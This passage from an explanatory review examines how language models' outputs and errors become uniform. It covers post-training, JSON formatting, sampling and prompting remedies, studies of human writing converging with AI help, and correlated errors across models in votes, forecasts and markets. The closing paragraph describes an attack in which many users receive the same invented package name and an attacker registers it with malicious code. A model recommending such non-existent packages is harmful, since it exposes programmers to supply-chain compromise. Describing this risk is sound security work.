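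Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38 per cent on a set of programming problems. In creative writing, the trained models' stories beat the base model's in more than 97 per cent of comparisons. The stories' vocabulary became more varied while their content grew more alike, though the models still produced logically distinct stories.

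### Training on other models' output

Developers often use one model's answers to train another, which could spread the first model's most frequent answers between companies. The clearest sign would be a new model repeating unusual answers from the model used to train it. Parikh found that models from the same family share rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict, but this may also be because they share pretraining text and methods.

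Evidence of copying between companies is weaker. Jiang and colleagues noticed that models from OpenAI and Alibaba gave answers unusually similar to those of other companies' models. They suggest shared data or contamination with model-written text as possible causes, but the companies keep their training details secret.

Parikh never got "serendipity" from the OLMo 3.1 32B base model in 199 valid answers to "Pick a word." The word made up 14 per cent of answers after fine-tuning, then fell to 2 per cent by the end of training. The fine-tuning data included a simulated random-word tool, written by a model, that returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This is a small clue that fine-tuning data may affect which answers a model repeats, though Parikh treats the link as a correlation.

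Training a model on other models' output does not necessarily make its answers uniform. DeepSeek trained its V3-0324 model partly on output from its R1 model, and V3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the census's 96 categories. V3.2's training history also includes model-written reasoning, but V3.2 gave the same answer all eight times in only 7 categories. Both come from the same base model, so DeepSeek's later choices account for the difference.

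### Structured output

The requested format can narrow answers further. Software often asks a model to reply in JSON, a format that labels each piece of data so that another program can read it. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, repeated an earlier, smaller version of the census with requests for JSON. The share of "serendipity" rose from 41 to 64 per cent, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. The most common answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories.

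XML, another labelled format, had a similar effect across the categories. The data formats YAML and CSV had no reliable effect, and asking for the answer in square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh therefore suspects the effect comes from training for tool use, where models learn to answer in JSON and XML. Forcing the output to fit the format added almost nothing to the effect of asking for it.

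These answers were closer to those of other models, but most were no more repetitive within a single model than in ordinary chat. In one exception, Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in ordinary chat but always did in JSON. A company that tests a model in a chat window may therefore overestimate how varied its answers will be in an automated product.

### Sampling settings

Changing how the system samples tokens is an easy remedy, but it works poorly when one answer is much more likely than the others. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined requests to choose evenly among several options. More than 94 per cent of calls returned the same option. In some cases, the odds of the most likely option over an alternative exceeded e^14, or about 1.2 million to one. Raising the temperature to 2 would reduce those odds to their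 square root, about 1,100 to one.

Jiang and colleagues tried *min-p sampling*, which discards tokens much less likely than the top one so that the system can use a high temperature without producing nonsense. Even at a temperature of 2, 81 per cent of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.7, though fewer exceeded 0.9. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this result is little evidence about other remedies, because they had found no sign that min-p increases variety when they reanalysed human ratings collected by its inventors.

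Deployers can use these settings only if the developer allows it. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models answered with as much variety as before, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5.

### Prompting for variety

Users can ask for less typical answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor requests on 15 models, including one with an instruction to act as a poet known for startling imagery and another with an instruction to avoid whatever most models would say. With the strongest rewordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify also roughly doubled, and the researchers did not establish whether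 the answers were still as good.

If everyone uses the same rewording, they may converge on a different answer, as the models did on durians. In Parikh's earlier panel, asking for an unusual fruit raised the number of different fruits from 4 to 12, but three fruits made up 84 per cent of the answers.

A technique called Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of requesting five jokes about coffee. According to Liu, the technique's inventors recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. The technique requires longer output. The random draw is essential because users who all take the first joke from similar lists would again get similar jokes.

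Users can add such instructions themselves, but they have little reason to if their own answer looks fine and they can't see anyone else's. Deployers can build the instructions into a product so that users don't have to do anything. That matters in judging who could have avoided the sameness.

### Asking the user for more detail

A request for an email or a holiday plan leaves many choices open. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) argues that models fill these gaps with majority tastes, so outputs become alike in the details that users leave out. A user can supply the details, or a developer or deployer can make the chatbot ask for them.

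Answering questions takes effort, and Park and colleagues model the trade-off between asking users what they want and guessing. A user gains one point for each detail the system guesses correctly and none for a detail the user has to supply. Suppose a plan has three details, and 90 per cent of users want the standard choice for all of them while 10 per cent want the opposite. Guessing the standard choices earns an average of 2.7 points. Asking one question reveals the user's type but leaves only two details to guess, for 2 points. The best policy on average is therefore to ask nothing and give every user the same plan, even though the minority gets nothing it wants. If the two groups were equal in size, guessing would earn only 1.5 points on average, and asking would be better.

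The researchers also used the sushi preferences of 5,000 people, with a lower penalty for each question. Asking about four of the ten types of sushi gave the best average result. When they gave more weight to the worst-served users, the best number of types to ask about rose to nine or ten. In their theoretical model, however, giving more weight to fairness did not always make outputs more varied, because at some point the best policy was to ask fewer questions.

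### Training that rewards variety

Developers can also change what training rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a method that gives good but rare answers enough extra reward to make them as likely as a good common one. The extra reward is β times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two original probabilities. For answers at 80 and 2 per cent and a β of 0.1, it is 0.1 × ln 40, or about 0.37. In their experiments, this increased variety without reducing quality. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different method, DivPO, which keeps rare but high-quality answers when selecting training examples.

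Training that rewards variety can also create it where nobody wants it. Jain and colleagues trained a Llama model with DARLING, a method that rewards variety along with quality, and found that answers also became less uniform on questions with a single correct answer. A developer would need to reward variety only on tasks with many good answers, such as writing a motto, and not on questions about drug doses.

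Jiang and colleagues note that training can preserve variety without relying on users to choose the right settings. For closed models, that training is largely up to the developer. Deployers can fine-tune open-weight models themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on suitable examples can bring variety closer to a chosen target, whether a model starts with too little or too much.

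## Whether people's own work becomes more alike

People who receive the same suggestion can still produce different work, because they can edit it, combine it with their own ideas or ignore it. Suppose a chatbot gives the same answer 80 per cent of the time, so that both users in 64 per cent of pairs receive it. If a quarter of users keep what they get and everyone else writes something unique, 20 per cent of people end up with that answer, and only 4 per cent of pairs share it. Both people in a pair must keep the answer for their work to match, so the chance of a match is proportional to the square of the share who keep it. This example is simplified, since many real users will change the wording but keep the idea.

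### Nineteen studies combined

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with AI to people working without it. Their statistical model allowed for the likelihood that results from the same study would be similar. They found that people who used AI produced work that was slightly more alike, and that chance would not readily explain the difference.

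*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same number of studies and results, reports an effect size of d = 0.334. This means that the average similarity score was about a third of a standard deviation higher for AI users than for unaided people, where the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. It does not mean that people's work became a third more alike. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, 63 per cent of the AI users' scores are above the average for unaided people, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Nobody would notice an effect of this size by reading a handful of texts.

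Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker when they listed uses for an object such as a paperclip, perhaps because a looser task gives them more ways to depart from the chatbot's suggestions. Most of the studies tested text-based tools, so the average is weak evidence about other kinds of work, such as music.

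### Better stories that resemble one another

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran the early experiment that set the pattern for this research. They asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned the writers to get no help, to have the option of requesting one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, or to have the option of requesting up to five. The writers could read these ideas but not copy and paste them. Nearly nine in ten of those who could request an idea did so.

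Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers could use AI. Stories by writers who could request five AI ideas scored 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. Usefulness meant how well a story suited its audience and how publishable it seemed. For writers who could request only one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 per cent. Writers who had done badly on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and the most creative writers gained little.

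The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points among writers offered one idea and 0.72 points among those offered five. These increases equal about 11 and 9 per cent of the range of scores among unaided stories. These percentages are rough because the range depends on the two most extreme stories, but similarity clearly rose in both groups. Offering five ideas instead of one improved the ratings but reduced similarity only slightly.

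The writers could not word their own requests or reply to the model, as people normally can, and eight sentences leave little room to move away from a starting idea. Later experiments have relaxed some of these limits. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Doshi, Hauser and their co-authors describe four studies in different settings, including this one, in which AI improved individual work but made the collection less varied. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* describes another experiment, which asked people to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT, 94 per cent overlapped with others in concept. The institute chose this as a striking example, so it probably overstates the usual effect, but it fits the finding that tightly defined problems produce the most convergence.

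The similarity may outlast the use of AI. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave 61 students creative tasks on seven consecutive days. About half of the students used ChatGPT, but only on days two to six. Their ideas were more creative than the other students' while they had it, but not on the seventh day. A month later, all the students listed uses for a sponge without AI. The average similarity was 0.39 among the former ChatGPT users and 0.33 among the others, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 at the start. The former users may have kept some of the kinds of answer they had seen during the week of tasks. The result is tentative because each group had only about 30 students and the follow-up used only one object. De Rooij and Biskjaer also treat the evidence for lasting effects as preliminary.

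### When AI ideas add variety

One large experiment found the opposite effect on variety. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), participants saw example ideas, which in some cases included both AI and human ones, before suggesting their own uses for an object. When people saw many AI ideas, their own ideas were more varied as a group but no more creative on average.

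The paper suggests that passive exposure to AI ideas may affect people differently from active use. Someone who asks a chatbot for an idea usually wants to use it, while someone who sees the same idea in a list and then has to think of a new one has a reason to avoid it. The participants also saw AI ideas alongside human ones, which gave them a wider range of starting points than a single chatbot reply would. The result therefore doesn't contradict the story experiment, but it does mean that AI can make people's work more or less varied, depending on how they encounter its suggestions.

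### What writers accept

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested more directly how far editing or rejecting AI suggestions keeps people's writing from becoming more alike. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and a request to a boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and the researchers logged every suggestion and what the writer did with it.

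Although the writers accepted only 12.3 per cent of the 12,015 suggestions, the model wrote 53 per cent of the average Indian participant's text and 42 per cent of the average American's. Many of the rejections involved little judgement, since writers dismissed 69 per cent of the rejected suggestions within half a second by continuing to type.

When participants wrote with AI, their texts became more alike within each country, and the Indian participants' writing moved towards the American style. The model's most common suggestions for food and festivals included pizza, sushi and Christmas, though it offered Indian examples once a writer had supplied some Indian context. Even when they chose Indian subjects, some Indian participants who used AI described their own food and festivals as a Western outsider might. The Indian participants also edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks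 than the Americans did, and each suggestion they accepted saved them less time.

Because the researchers assigned AI at random and recorded its use, they can attribute the change to the suggestions with some confidence. But the groups were small, with only 24 Indians writing unaided. The writers also saw suggestions whether they wanted them or not, as happens with autocomplete but not when someone opens a chatbot to ask for help.

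### Essays and papers since ChatGPT

Outside experiments, researchers rarely know who used AI. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 US college applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were less varied, both within each essay and between essays. The shift was strongest among applicants from minority groups.

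The researchers inferred AI use in this comparison from the date alone, and other things changed in those years. For example, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023, which may have changed what minority applicants chose to write about. So Moon's team also ran three controlled experiments, one of them with people from the same pool of applicants. There, using AI did produce more varied words and more similar ideas.

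Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, simulated AI help by having GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 existing student essays about car-free cities and the US electoral college, each under three different instructions. A related model then scored the essays' structure. After rewriting, the variance in how the essays linked their parts together fell by 70 to 78 per cent, which means the spread (standard deviation) roughly halved. That may be partly an improvement, if badly organised essays caught up with the rest.

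However, the rewritten essays became more varied in the perspectives they included. Whether some features converged depended on the instruction, and a more specific one made the depth of the essays' arguments more varied. No student chose or edited anything in this study, so it shows what would happen if everyone pasted in an essay and accepted the result.

The evidence from scientific writing is mixed. *AI是否正让文化和认知走向同质化* (刘, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports on a study of more than 400,000 scientific articles. The study found that authors published more after ChatGPT's release and that the articles became more alike in content and style. This study too only compares articles from before and after the release, and scientific fashions could also have made them more alike.

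Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, tried to identify individual AI-revised papers by training models to recognise the style of ChatGPT-revised text and applying them to more than 627,000 papers. AI use varied with authors' field, gender, career stage and native language, and their writing converged by different amounts. But a detector that looks for one style will select papers that share it, so some of the similarity among those papers comes from the method.

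Raccuglia, in a thesis at the University of Padua, examined more than 60,000 abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found no significant convergence in vocabulary or overall meaning, although style was changing. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 880,000 texts of various kinds, which found that language models made styles more alike but left the overall meaning unchanged.

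These results conflict with Moon's finding that ideas converged. How people use AI may explain part of the difference. A scientist who asks a chatbot to correct a finished abstract already has the content, so mainly the style can become more like other people's. An applicant who asks a chatbot what to write about may take the idea from it as well.

### Why each writer gains and the collection loses

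Suppose ten writers each contribute a story to an anthology. Each writer has a different idea, which readers would rate 6 out of 10. A chatbot then offers all of them the same new idea, which readers would rate 7. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a second story with the same idea adds nothing for someone who reads the whole book, so the book's value is the sum of the ratings of its different ideas.

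| Writers who take the chatbot's idea | Average rating of a story | Different ideas in the book | Value of the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 6.1 | 10 | 61 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 9 | 55 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 6 | 37 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 1 | 7 |

Each writer gains a point by taking the chatbot's idea, whatever the others do. The first writer to take it also improves the book. After that, each writer who switches replaces a distinct story with a repeat, and the book loses 6 points while the average rating keeps rising. A judge who scored the stories one at a time, as the raters in Doshi and Hauser's experiment did, would think the book was getting better.

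Two stories can share an idea and both be worth reading, so a repeat usually has some value. But if all ten writers switch, the book is worse unless each repeat is worth at least 5.9 of its 7 points to the reader.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each person leave the group worse off. In the anthology, though, the reader bears the loss. The writers have no reason to change what they do unless the reader's disappointment affects them. They may not notice the problem, because collective diversity can fall while each writer's work becomes more creative, as *The convergence paradox* points out.

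In science, too, AI may help individuals while narrowing what they study collectively. *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026) reports on an analysis of 41.3 million papers from nearly 50 years. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but research involving AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of knowledge. Much of that AI predates chatbots, and scientists who adopt new tools may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

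### Whether competition restores variety

The ten writers would choose differently if they had to share readers. If all ten used the chatbot's idea and it attracted 7 readers in total, each writer would get 0.7, whereas each could attract 6 with an idea of their own. Raghavan (2024) argues in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* that homogenisation is therefore unlikely to last in markets that reward novelty.

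In Raghavan's model, producers use an AI tool to make one of several types of content, and each type has a value. Producers who make the same type reduce one another's earnings. For a given aim, the tool ranks the types from most to least likely. Producers can make the probabilities more even by changing the prompt or the settings, but they can't make a lower-ranked type more likely than a higher-ranked one. This assumption represents how one tool's users tend to get similar results however they word their requests.

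In the simplest case, two producers use the same tool and choose between two types of content, worth 3 and 2. If both make the same type, they split its value. A producer with no competitor would always make the first type. If both competitors did so, each would earn only 1.5, so each has a reason to make the second type some of the time. In equilibrium, each makes the first type 80 per cent of the time. Making the first type then earns an average of 3 × (1 − 0.8/2) = 1.8 and making the second earns 2 × (1 − 0.2/2) = 1.8, so neither producer can gain by changing the mix.

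| Behaviour | Share of the first type | Chance that both make the same type | Average value to consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other | 100% | 100% | 3.0 |
| Each competes | 80% | 68% | 3.6 |
| Best mix for consumers | 60% | 52% | 3.8 |

Competition closes most of the gap in value but leaves the producers matching more often than is best for consumers. At a share of 60 per cent, the first type would earn a producer 2.1 and the second only 1.6, so both would shift back towards the first. Some of the extra earnings would come from the other producer and add nothing for consumers. Raghavan proves more generally that competition produces less variety than is best for society. More rivals or stronger penalties for matching increase variety, but not to the best level.

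A second tool can help more than a better prompt. If another tool ranks the second type first, one producer can always make the first type and the other the second. They earn 3 and 2, and consumers get the full value of 5. A tool that looks worse on its own can therefore be valuable in a crowded market. To test the model, Raghavan had language models play Scattergories, a word game that gives points only for valid answers that no other player has given. As predicted, the best language model to use depended on how strong the competition was.

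This remedy requires models that rank answers differently. In Parikh's one-word census, models from different companies mostly ranked the same trees, deserts and tools first, so a producer who switches models may get the same top answer from the second one. Developers would also have to find it worthwhile to build a model for people who want uncommon answers.

Competition also encourages people to differ only if somebody notices the similarity. College applicants compete for places, yet their essays became more alike in Moon and colleagues' data. Raters considered the later essays more creative, even when they looked at many together, because the more varied wording outweighed the loss of variety in ideas. If admissions officers read in the same way, an applicant gains little from an unusual idea.

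In the model, people who don't compete have no reason to differ. Raghavan's example is teachers who use AI to write problem sets. A teacher loses nothing if another school sets the same problems, at least until someone publishes the solutions online. The pupils may not lose much either, but people other than the producer can benefit from variety in ways that no market rewards. The model measures value by demand, so even its best mix for society leaves out kinds of work that nobody wants to buy or read now, even if they might turn out to be useful later.

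In much everyday writing, people have no financial reason to keep their own style. An Indian employee, for example, isn't paid to describe Diwali as her family would or to ask for leave in her own manner. Differences in how people write can also carry clues to their identity, personality and mental health, which researchers use. AI writing tools could make these clues harder to detect, according to Nature Asia, and writers earn nothing by preserving them.

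Some people do try to sound distinctive without being paid to. 刘 reports that a growing number avoid words and sentence patterns associated with AI because they fear readers will think a machine wrote their work. This probably preserves variety in wording more than in ideas, since a common idea is hard to spot in a single text.

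## When the same mistake reaches many people

The repeated outputs discussed so far have mostly been acceptable, such as a decent motto or a good story idea. Repeating a wrong output does a different kind of damage. Errors are *correlated* if, when one answer is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

Error rates alone don't determine how often models make the same mistake. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models that wrongly accept 10 and 5 per cent of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5 per cent of the time (0.10 × 0.05). If the better model errs only where the other does, this happens 5 per cent of the time, ten times as often, although each model is as accurate as before. Comparing their answers would expose 90 per cent of the better model's errors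 if the errors were independent, and none if the other model shared them all.

### Ten thousand errors, scattered or all at once

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot whether they can take two medicines together, and each has a 1 per cent chance of getting a wrong answer. The expected number of wrong answers is 10,000, however the errors are related. If the errors are independent, the actual number will be between about 9,800 and 10,200 95 per cent of the time. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 99 per cent chance that nobody is misinformed and a 1 per cent chance that all million people are. If they all ask about each of a hundred different pairs of medicines, the chatbot will misinform all of them about one pair, on average.

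Real cases lie between these extremes. With N people, an error rate of p and a correlation of r between any two people's errors, the standard deviation of the number of errors is

√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r))

| Correlation between two users' errors | Typical distance from 10,000 errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 99,500 |

Two users who compare notes would hardly notice a correlation of 0.01, but across a million users it makes the typical deviation from the expected total as large as that total.

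Bunching matters when the capacity to respond is limited. Suppose a poisons helpline can deal with 20,000 callers on each occasion. If 10,000 scattered people take the wrong medicines each time, it can help them all. If a million people do so at once, on one occasion in a hundred, it has to turn 980,000 away, which averages 9,800 people without help per occasion. Bunching occasionally helps. A manufacturer that has to recall a whole batch because of one faulty item is better off if all the faults are in the same batch.

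Bunching also matters to people who check with one another. If two friends' errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 times, and whenever just one is wrong, their answers will conflict and give them a reason to look further. If they share every error, comparing answers will never reveal a mistake.

Someone who asks alone and acts on the answer faces a 1 per cent risk whether or not errors are correlated across users. Correlation also doesn't change the expected total loss when people's losses are separate and simply add up, as when a chatbot's mistake costs every affected user a pound. Over thousands of different questions, even mistakes that reach many users at once largely average out.

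### What a second opinion is worth

The classic argument for asking several people is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. It applies when each member of a group has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and their errors are independent. Under those conditions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 70 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 78 per cent of the time and a majority of nine 90 per cent.

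Both conditions matter. If all nine members copy one source, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single member. If a common misconception leaves each member with only a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of nine independent members is right 27 per cent of the time, and a bigger group does worse.

For errors that are partly correlated, a standard formula gives the *effective number of independent answers*:

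N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here N is the number of answers and r is the average correlation between the errors of any two. The average of n independent estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate, and the average of N correlated ones has (1 + (N − 1)r)/N of it. Setting these equal and solving for n gives the effective number. Ten answers with a correlation of 0.68 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent answers.

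| Correlation between errors | Ten answers are worth | Any number of answers is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit in the last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.68, a thousand answers are worth hardly more than ten.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on rough numerical estimates. When one model answered a question repeatedly, its errors varied independently around an average, so averaging its answers reduces the random variation but leaves the average error, or bias. Adding a second model would help if its bias were different, but the models' biases were correlated at 0.83, or 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that give less weight to extreme questions.

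One cause of shared bias is a gap in the training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses the case where several models learn from the same sample and it contains no example of some rare group. All the models may then fail on that group, and training more models on the same data won't help. For example, if one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, a random sample of 1,000 patients has a 37 per cent chance of including nobody with it. With 5,000 patients the chance falls below 1 per cent.

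The effective number also cannot determine how often a whole group fails at once, because it depends only on how pairs of answers are related. Chen (2026) proves this limit of pairwise correlations in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. The table shows it for two groups of three models, with the questions divided into four equal parts.

| Part of the questions | Models that fail in the red group | Models that fail in the blue group |
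|---|---|---|
| First quarter | A, B and C | none |
| Second quarter | A | A and B |
| Third quarter | B | A and C |
| Fourth quarter | C | B and C |

In both groups, every model is wrong half the time and every pair of models has a correlation of zero, so the formula gives a count of three independent answers. Yet all three red models fail together on a quarter of the questions, and the blue models never do. The formula is a useful summary, but it does not give the accuracy of a majority vote, which would be wrong 25 per cent of the time in the red group and 75 per cent in the blue one.

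### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly. In one dataset, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, each question had three wrong options. Two models choosing among these at random would pick the same one a third of the time, but the average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair picked the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

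Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes may be common to all of them.

Models can be expected to agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. The agreement still matters in practice. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but no one could tell which one by counting votes.

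Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the one that 100 people chose most often. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. If the errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94 per cent of the time. It was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model scored 71.8 per cent.

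Even when all nine models agreed, as they did on 319 pairs, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous vote would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time. By the same formula, on three sets of sentences, ten people's answers were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, while the nine models' answers were worth between 2.2 and 2.5. This comparison somewhat favours people, because a mistake that most people make would count as the correct answer.

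### Forecasts and markets

Forecasting is a useful test because outcomes show which forecasts were right. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old models. The events had already happened, so Spiro repeated the analysis without questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training, and the results barely changed.

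Spiro measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. At the average of 0.77, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites earlier work that puts the correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

Part of the models' correlation comes from the events themselves. Two forecasters who gave every question a 50 per cent chance would have perfectly correlated errors, even though neither had picked up a false belief from the other or from a common source. The range for human forecasters comes from other research, so the size of the gap between them and the models is uncertain. But all three models did share a bias toward overestimating the chance that the answer would be yes.

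Spiro then tested whether the models' errors had spread to people. On 179 questions, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with its forecasts from February 2023 or later. The forecasts had moved towards what the models would later predict, but also towards the true outcomes. Once he allowed for the movement towards the true outcomes, he detected no influence from the models.

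The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size, so it can't rule out some influence. Metaculus users are also among the people least likely to defer to a chatbot, because their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models'. Before ChatGPT's launch, the community's errors already varied by topic in a similar way to the models' errors. This suggests that the models learned some of their biases from people, but the comparison covers only five topics.

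In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) replaced the human crowd with ten copies of a small Llama model, which bet against one another on questions with two possible answers. Prices in such a market are supposed to combine what different traders know. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy working alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so ten copies did no better than one, but not clearly worse. Markets of five to 40 copies had similar results.

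Across four model families, copies of the same model had an average error correlation of 0.68, which makes ten copies equivalent to 1.4 independent forecasters. Different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to 2.2. The questions probably raised both correlations because they came from a test built around common misconceptions.

The market study also links shared errors to the preference training that narrows a model's answers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, this training raised accuracy from 68 to 78 per cent, but it also raised the error correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75. Someone who wanted one answer would prefer the trained model, but combining answers from many copies of it would provide less independent information.

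### Asking another company's model

Choosing a model from another company helps less than it might seem. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel were all from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Gorbett and colleagues inferred which claims models accepted from the models' internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. How often two models are both wrong depends on their accuracy as well as their correlation, so a more independent checker may not help if it makes more mistakes.

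Deliberately choosing different models modestly reduces errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), majority votes in groups of models selected for diversity gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100, compared with 15.4 in similar groups that answered the same number of questions.

Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, compared with the 2.3 per cent predicted from correlations between pairs of models. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one model, but when models had to write their own answers to these questions, all the models tested failed on the same 12.7 per cent. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate joint failure, since with enough models one is likely to pick the right option. When every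 model is wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can help.

### Whether hard questions explain the correlation

Models could fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose two models never miss the easy half of a test, and each has a 40 per cent chance of missing any question in the hard half, independently of the other model. Each then has an overall error rate of 20 per cent. If their errors were independent across the whole test, both would be wrong on 4 per cent of questions. Instead, both are wrong on 8 per cent (half of 0.4²), which gives a correlation of 0.25 that comes entirely from the questions' differing difficulty.

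In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the datasets Kim and colleagues had used, adding each question's difficulty to the baseline. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Whether models agree "too much" therefore depends on how much agreement the analyst decides to expect.

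However, the analysis estimates difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has learned the same false fact, questions about that fact will look hard, and the baseline will include the shared error it was meant to reveal. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this with OpenAI's models, which appear almost unrelated when analysed alone but correlated when other companies' models are added. They conclude that the data can't show whether the models are independent or so alike that the method misses the similarity.

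Kohli used disagreement among people as an outside measure of difficulty, sorted the sentence pairs by it, and calculated how well independent models would have done at each level. In the main test, difficulty explained 6.8 per cent of the gap between the panel's expected and actual accuracy, or 13.5 per cent with finer sorting. It explained at most about a third of the gap in any dataset. This answers part of the objection, although sentences that people find easy may still be hard for models for reasons unrelated to their training.

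When two models give the same wrong answer, they falsely reassure someone who wants a second opinion, whether the question was hard or the models' training data contained the same mistake. The cause matters more when deciding what to do about the error. If the question is hard for everyone, a human expert may fail too, and the sensible response is to find more evidence. If the models share a misconception, a person or a reference book could correct it.

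### Invented software packages

Programmers build much of their software from packages, existing code that they download by name from public registries. Chatbots that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Even at the same error rate, these mistakes are more dangerous when many users receive the same invented name. If only one user receives it, the download fails and the user loses a few minutes. But if many do, an attacker can register the name for a package of malicious code, which later users who follow the advice will install.

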